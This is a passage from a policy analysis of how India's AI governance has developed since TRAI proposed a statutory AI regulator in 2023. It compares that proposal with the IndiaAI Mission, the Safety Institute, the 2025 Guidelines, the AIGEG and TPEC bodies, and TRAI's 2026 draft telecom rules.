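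Vaishnaw was firmer on 23 October, when he said AI's risks now warranted a law and additional regulation. That is a clear change from April 2023 and December 2025. It brings the government closer to TRAI on the need for legislation, but not on the need for an independent authority. In these reported statements, neither Vaishnaw nor Krishnan credited TRAI's advice or committed to a new regulator.

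The ministry attributed the consultation paper's delay to developments in advanced AI models, Hindustan Times reported on 6 December 2026 in *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*.

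## The bodies India created and how they compare with AIDAI

Since TRAI's report, India has set up a national AI programme, a safety institute, a coordinating group of ministers and senior officials, and a committee of experts. The government created all four by executive decision, so unlike the proposed AIDAI, none has powers set by an Act of Parliament. They can fund projects, test systems, coordinate ministries and give advice, but they cannot fine a company or order it to withdraw an AI system.

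### The IndiaAI Mission and its safety institute

The Union Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission on 7 March 2024, with a budget of 10,371.92 crore rupees over five years (a crore is ten million, and the total was about 1.25 billion US dollars at the time). The mission is mainly a spending programme. In the budget given in the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), 44% of the money goes to computing capacity, and most of the rest goes to finance for start-ups and a centre that develops Indian AI models. The "Safe & Trusted AI" part receives 20.46 crore rupees, which is about 0.2% of the total and a fifth of the allowance for overheads and contingencies.

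The mission has grown fastest in computing and data. It planned for at least 10,000 graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models. By February 2026 it had more than 38,000 and a target of 100,000, according to *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an explainer from the government's Press Information Bureau. The mission's data platform, AIKosh, then held more than 9,500 datasets, up from 1,500 the previous August. AIKosh does part of what TRAI wanted from AIDAI by giving start-ups and researchers access to data. But contributors control who uses their data, and the platform cannot require a state government or a company to share any.

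MeitY set up the IndiaAI Safety Institute in 2025 under the mission's safety heading. In mid-January, *India's AI Governance Guidelines Report* (Sridhar, 2025) said the ministry was still considering one, and by November MeitY's national AI framework described it as recently established. The framework recommended giving the existing institute adequate resources, so the February explainer was imprecise in listing it among institutions still to be created.

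The institute researches AI risks, tests systems, drafts standards and advises regulators and companies. It can work through a central office and partner institutions, and it represents India in the international network of such institutes. Its listed functions do not include demanding access to a model or delaying a release. A company could therefore refuse to have its model tested, unless a regulator required the test. The mission's budget has no separate line for the institute, which shares the 20.46 crore rupees with projects on subjects such as bias and privacy.

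### The January 2025 draft

On 9 November 2023, less than four months after TRAI reported, MeitY formed a subcommittee on AI governance, headed by Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. It worked under the advisory group, chaired by the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, that ministers later mentioned in Parliament.

MeitY published the subcommittee's draft in early January 2025. Storyboard18's *MeitY releases AI governance guidelines report* described its proposal for a permanent Inter-Ministerial AI Coordination Committee. A technical secretariat inside MeitY would support the committee and run a database of AI incidents, such as system failures and discriminatory outcomes. At first, only public bodies would have to report incidents, while private firms could do so voluntarily (Hindustan Times, 2025).

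The subcommittee advised against making the committee or the secretariat a statutory authority "at this stage", whereas TRAI had called for one "immediately". According to the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, the subcommittee's reason was that such a decision would first need significant analysis of gaps, requirements and unintended outcomes. The subcommittee put more weight on enforcing existing laws. Sridhar reported that it also preferred, at least initially, rules for particular uses of AI to a licensing system for companies.

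The Centre for Internet and Society accepted that the subcommittee had valid reasons for caution, but doubted that coordination within government was enough to manage AI's risks. It asked for safeguards to let officials in a MeitY secretariat make independent decisions. It also warned that industry experts could capture the secretariat, and suggested capping their share of its positions. It was also concerned about the incident database, because a database records harm that has already happened and cannot replace an assessment before a system goes into use.

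Sridhar objected mainly to voluntary commitments, which she argued create no effective obligations towards citizens and depend on the goodwill of technology companies. The Internet Governance Project's *India's Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025) started from the complaint that "AI" is a misleading name for machine learning applications that have been in use for 30 years. If that is right, it weakens the case for any special AI institution, including the coordinating committee.

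### The final Guidelines

The consultation closed on 27 February 2025, a month later than first planned, according to IndiaAI. It drew more than 2,500 submissions. In July MeitY appointed a drafting committee, again under Ravindran. The committee reviewed the submissions and wrote the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025).

MeitY released the Guidelines in November 2025, although some sources date them to the AI Impact Summit of February 2026. MeitY's Jitin Prasada told the Rajya Sabha that they were released on 5 November, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025). A launch notice from the Bureau (2025), with a link to the text, was online the next day. The Bureau's explainer of 15 February 2026 described the Guidelines as "releasing" at the summit, and Nadkarni also dated them to it. But the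 November text discusses the summit as a future event, so the summit was at most a second launch.

Ravindran's committee concluded from its assessment of the risks that India did not yet need a separate AI law. It argued that existing laws could deal with many of the risks. For example, the IT Act and the criminal code cover impersonation by deepfake, and the data protection law covers the use of personal data to train a model without consent. The committee also wanted to avoid burdensome rules while the industry was young, and to collect evidence of actual harm in India before designing stricter ones. Voluntary measures might later become mandatory, with sector regulators enforcing them. The committee's long-term plan also included new laws for new risks.

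The Guidelines leave enforcement to India's existing regulators. The Reserve Bank and the finance ministry, for instance, would apply them in finance. The committee advised regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences "unless deemed necessary". It acknowledged that India had no lead regulator for emerging technologies and that existing regulators had limited capacity. TRAI had cited much the same gap to argue for a new authority, but the committee called for better coordination instead.

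The committee reached its view on a new law before existing laws had been fully checked, and in the same document it called for an urgent and comprehensive review to find gaps in them. Its examples suggest that some gaps are large. The laws it listed for discrimination by AI recruitment tools deal with disability, transgender people, wages, and the castes and tribes that the constitution protects. Each covers particular groups or grounds, and none is a general ban on unfair treatment in private hiring.

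The Guidelines introduce no new statutory mechanisms such as independent audits, appeals or oversight bodies, as the government acknowledged in a December 2025 statement to Parliament, published by the Press Information Bureau. The government overstated what the Guidelines can do when it said in the same statement that they "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems". The committee wrote that high-risk uses in areas such as health or finance "may require additional safeguards", but a company that ignored this advice would face consequences only if it also broke an existing law or a regulator's rules.

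Parliament's committee on information technology was less satisfied with existing law. In March 2026 it recommended that the government explore comprehensive legislation against the misuse of AI, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary*.

### The two orders of 13 April 2026

The Guidelines proposed an AI Governance Group to coordinate policy across ministries and a Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC) to advise it. MeitY has set up both through office memoranda, which are administrative orders that need no vote in Parliament. MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026) created the first body under a longer name, and its *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026) created the second on the same date. Rediff's *India Forms AI Governance Body Led by Ashwini Vaishnaw* reported the ministry's announcement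 of the AIGEG three days later. The ministry could change or dissolve either body with another order, and neither memorandum includes a budget.

AIGEG took over the Governance Group's proposed functions almost word for word. It coordinates ministries and regulators, and studies risks and gaps in the law. It can issue guidelines to hold firms accountable for breaches of existing law, but it cannot make binding rules. In April 2026, Aryan reported that a new inter-ministerial group was preparing to argue for a unified legal framework. This group appears to be AIGEG. If so, AIGEG began to question the Guidelines' position on legislation almost as soon as it was created.

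The coordinating group's membership differs more from the plan. Ravindran's committee had suggested the Principal Scientific Adviser as chair and places for regulators, including TRAI, the competition authority, the Data Protection Board and the Reserve Bank. MeitY instead made its own minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the chair and included no regulators. It also left out the home and foreign ministries, which the committee had suggested. Nadkarni noted that the absence of regulators had raised doubts about how comprehensive the arrangement was. Their absence is odd because the system relies on regulators for enforcement. TRAI had offered to do the work of a national AI regulator but did not get a seat, although the head of DoT did.

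The "Economic" in AIGEG's name reflects its second job, which is to assess AI's effects on jobs and sort uses of AI into categories such as "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". It has this job because the government's Economic Survey had called for an authority to align the spread of AI with conditions in the labour market, according to Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy*. AIGEG sorts uses by whether India has the data, skills and laws for them and whether workers can adjust, whereas TRAI wanted AIDAI to sort them by the harm they could do. The two methods can therefore rate the same use differently. For example, a credit model with good data and trained staff might be ready to deploy but still treat some castes unfairly.

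TPEC has six members. MeitY's most senior civil servant chairs it, and the others are two academics, Ravindran and Rajat Moona, and one representative each from Nasscom, DSCI and the hardware makers' association MAIT. Industry bodies therefore hold half the seats, which is the risk the Centre for Internet and Society had raised. TRAI's proposed panel would have been larger and more varied, but it too reserved no seat for civil society.

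### AIDAI's functions compared

| Function | TRAI's proposal | Arrangement since 2023 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rules | AIDAI regulates AI in every sector | MeitY makes rules for online content; sector regulators make rules for their industries | Left to existing regulators |
| Risk classification | AIDAI sorts uses by potential harm | AIGEG sorts uses by readiness; the Guidelines also propose a framework based on harm | Given to a non-statutory body |
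| Expert advice | Multi Stakeholder Body advises AIDAI | TPEC advises AIGEG | Given to a non-statutory body |
| Testing | AIDAI promotes regulatory sandboxes | IndiaAI Safety Institute tests systems | Given to a non-statutory body |
| Standards | AIDAI works with standards bodies | The institute drafts standards; national and telecom standards bodies publish them | Shared between a non-statutory body and existing bodies |
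| Data sharing | AIDAI oversees digitisation, sharing and monetisation | AIKosh offers voluntary sharing | Given to a non-statutory body, in a weaker form |
| Personal data | AIDAI writes a framework for ethical use | Data Protection Board enforces the 2023 data protection law | Left to a separate statutory regulator |
| Enforcement | AIDAI monitors compliance and makes recommendations | Sector regulators and courts apply existing law | Left to existing regulators |
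| Single authority for all sectors | AIDAI, under an Act of Parliament | None | Absent |

No row counts as "adopted", because the government gave none of these functions to the kind of body TRAI wanted. Expert advice is the closest match. TRAI's panel would also have been advisory, so the lack of statutory powers matters less for advice than for rule-making.

The Data Protection Board is the only new body in the table with a statutory basis, and its job is narrower than AIDAI's. Sridhar wrote in January 2025 that the government had not yet constituted the board and that the final data protection law had significantly diluted the board's powers. By February 2026, the Press Information Bureau was describing the board as the law's statutory enforcer. The board can investigate a company that misuses personal data to profile people with AI. But if a bank uses lawfully collected data in a model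 that unfairly refuses loans, that is mainly a matter for the Reserve Bank.

AIDAI's advantage on enforcement is also smaller than the table suggests. TRAI's proposal did not give AIDAI explicit power to fine or inspect, while the Reserve Bank already has strong powers over banks. Existing regulators may therefore be better equipped to oversee AI in finance than AIDAI would have been. The lack of AIDAI matters more for uses that no regulator supervises closely, such as AI tools for private recruitment.

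### Whether TRAI influenced the result

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* from Ravindran's committee do not cite TRAI's 2023 report. They mention TRAI only as the telecom regulator and as a possible member of the Governance Group. Hindustan Times, the Centre for Internet and Society and Sridhar all wrote about the January 2025 draft, and none of them connected it with TRAI's proposal.

Missing citations are weak evidence, however. The committee's reference list also leaves out two papers on responsible AI that NITI Aayog published in 2021, although they are a plausible source for several of the committee's ideas. Two years before TRAI reported, NITI Aayog had proposed rules in proportion to risk, a leading role for existing regulators and an independent advisory council. Hindustan Times noted that the draft's incident database echoed another of NITI Aayog's 2021 recommendations. The committee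 could also have heard about TRAI's proposal from one of its members, Avinash Agarwal, who came from DoT.

Even so, the features that AIDAI and the new bodies share have other likely origins. The committee openly adapted its seven principles from a Reserve Bank report of August 2025. Regulatory sandboxes, which both TRAI and the committee supported, had existed in Indian insurance since 2019. MeitY is the lead ministry for AI, as TRAI advised, but it was already leading on AI policy before that advice. The statutory regulator was the most distinctive part of TRAI's proposal, and the committee chose a different model.

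That model looks much more like what Nasscom and DSCI had asked for in 2022: an office to coordinate ministries, a search for gaps in existing laws, and narrow amendments where needed. Debjani Ghosh, then Nasscom's president, sat on the subcommittee from 2023 and later on the drafting committee, so the industry had a direct part in the drafting. It does not appear to have changed its position on a new regulator. Her role does not prove that Nasscom's submission to TRAI shaped the Guidelines, because NITI Aayog had supported a similar approach earlier.

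Not all members opposed regulation. Sharad Sharma of iSPIRT, who had signed the 2023 open letter about catastrophic risks from AI, was also on both bodies. iSPIRT promotes the "techno-legal" approach that the committee adopted, in which, for example, software can release personal data only when it receives a digital record of the person's consent. The committee acknowledged that this approach is limited, because controls on training data do little to govern what a model does after training.

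### TRAI's draft guidelines for telecoms

TRAI's draft guidelines of October 2026 are meant to apply the national Guidelines to telecoms. They would require companies to have board-approved AI policies, sort their AI systems into three risk classes, get approval before deploying them, and report incidents to TRAI.

The draft keeps the risk-based approach of 2023 and the idea of running some checks before a system is used. Requiring approval before use goes further than the voluntary measures that Ravindran's committee preferred. Incident reports would give TRAI information that its 2023 list of functions did not clearly guarantee AIDAI. TRAI may have taken this addition from finance rather than from its own earlier work. The Reserve Bank report behind the national principles had already recommended board-approved AI policies and a tiered system for reporting failures, as the committee noted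 in the Guidelines.

TRAI's draft leaves out most of what made the 2023 proposal ambitious. It creates no new authority or advisory panel and gives TRAI no role in national data policy. It would cover an operator that uses AI to manage its network, but not a bank that uses AI to decide on loans or a hospital that uses it for diagnosis. This narrower scope lets TRAI act without waiting for Parliament, because it already has powers over telecom companies. It also brings TRAI back to DoT's original 2019 request.
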